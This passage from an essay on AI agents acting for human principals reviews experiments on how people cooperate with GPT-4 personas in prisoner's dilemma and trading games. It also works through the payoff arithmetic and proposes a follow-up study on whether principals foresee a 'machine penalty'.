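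The agent's persona made a large difference in one-shot games, where players have no financial reason to cooperate. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each time. The two players exchanged four messages before choosing. Some students played each other, and the rest played GPT-4 with one of three personas.

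| Persona | What the prompt aimed for | How students treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Helping the human partner | Cooperated less than with people |
| Fair | Balancing its own and the shared interest, with slightly more weight on its own | Cooperated about as much as with people |
| Selfish | Its own interest only | Cooperated least |

The cooperative agents kept their promises and almost always cooperated, yet people didn't treat them as well as they treated each other. When students estimated how often others in their group had cooperated, the answers of those who had faced cooperative agents were widely split. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a division between people who thought such kindness should be repaid and people who saw it as something to exploit. Students who had faced fair agents expected more cooperation from each other than students in any other group did, including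 the group in which people played each other.

The fair agents sometimes broke a promise, mainly to avoid risk or an unequal result. Wang and colleagues link these occasional breaches to more human cooperation. This doesn't mean a principal should tell her agent to lie occasionally, because the link comes from pooling three personas that differed in many other ways, and the agents that never broke a promise were the cooperative ones. Perhaps students valued the fair agents' readiness to protect themselves, and broken promises were one sign of it.

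If these results carry over to agents with principals, "always cooperate" is a poor instruction for a one-shot game, even when the principal wants to be generous. "Be fair, but look after my interests too" should attract more cooperation. In the negotiation tournament, by contrast, warm agents did well because they reached more deals, which require both sides to agree. A player in a social dilemma can exploit a cooperator without any agreement.

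Attracting cooperation isn't the same as earning the most points, however. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates in a share x of its games, against partners who cooperate in a share p of theirs, earns on average

points = 1 + 4p − x(1 + p)

Suppose a fair agent cooperates 90% of the time and other players cooperate with it 50% of the time, while a selfish agent never cooperates and others cooperate with it 20% of the time. The fair agent earns 1.65 points and the selfish one 1.80. To do as well, the fair agent would need others to cooperate about 55% of the time. An agent that always cooperates, and gets cooperation 35% of the time, earns only 1.05. These rates are invented, but under them a selfish principal could still prefer a selfish instruction even though it makes other players less cooperative.

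An individual who tells their agent to play fairly would also gain less from doing so than the experiment suggests. Students who faced machines each met only one persona, so they could learn over ten rounds what to expect from "intelligent machines". When everyone writes a different instruction, other players will judge an unfamiliar agent partly by the agents they have met before. Messages may help them tell fair agents from selfish ones, but the selfish personas often promised to cooperate and then defected.

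A good reputation for agents is then a public good, which principals help maintain when they write fair instructions and take advantage of when they write selfish ones. People who would have cooperated in person might defect through an agent because earlier agents defected and everyone now expects it.

### When an agent benefits the rest of the table

Other players can also gain from someone's agent. In *Choose Your Agent*, some participants in the three-player trading games made all their own proposals, even though they could have handed their turn to the agent. They earned 21.6% more than people in an earlier study without AI and did slightly better than players in the same games who used the agent to make proposals.

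The agents tended to propose larger and less even trades than people did. Players who accepted these trades gained more, while the agents' own side gained slightly less on average. When the AI only recommended a move, people often changed or ignored its suggestions, and the benefit to other players largely disappeared.

The evidence for this benefit is weak. The 21.6% difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.16), and the comparison group had only 72 people, all from the earlier study. People also chose whether to use the agent, so those who never did may have been better traders to begin with.

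Two features of the design also limit what principals can learn from the experiment. First, participants decided privately whether to use the AI, so opponents saw no label to react to, as with secret delegation in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues. Second, the researchers wrote the agent's prompt. Principals who wrote their own might ask for the best possible deal on every trade, and their agents could then stop making the concessions that had helped everyone else.

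### Do principals see it coming?

How other players treat an agent can affect its instructions only if the person writing them anticipates that treatment or learns about it from experience. No experiment appears to have tested whether people expect a machine penalty and adjust their instructions for it.

The closest evidence is about whether people delegate at all. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, supported players delegated 38% of their decisions when the opponent could respond to the delegation and 41% when it was secret. The researchers suggest that players may have anticipated worse treatment. But participants also rated open delegation as slightly less appropriate than secret delegation, which may also be why some players avoided it. The difference of three percentage points is small, and these players wrote no instructions.

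Researchers could test this directly by telling half of the principals that their opponents will know they are facing an agent, and the other half that their opponents won't know. All principals would then write an instruction and estimate how often people cooperate with an agent and with a person, with a bonus for accurate estimates. Researchers could then check whether principals expect people to cooperate less with an agent, and whether those who do write different instructions when their opponents will know.

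The prisoner's dilemma alone would be a poor choice for this test, because a principal who cares only about points should ask for defection in both groups, whether or not she foresees the penalty. A stag hunt with a threshold between the two cooperation rates would work better, because the same principal should ask for cooperation only if her agent is secret.

Misjudging the penalty in either direction would be harmful. Principals who expect no penalty will send cooperative agents to partners who are warier than they think. Those who expect too large a penalty will tell their agents to defect against people who would have cooperated, which will give those people good reason to distrust the next agent they meet.
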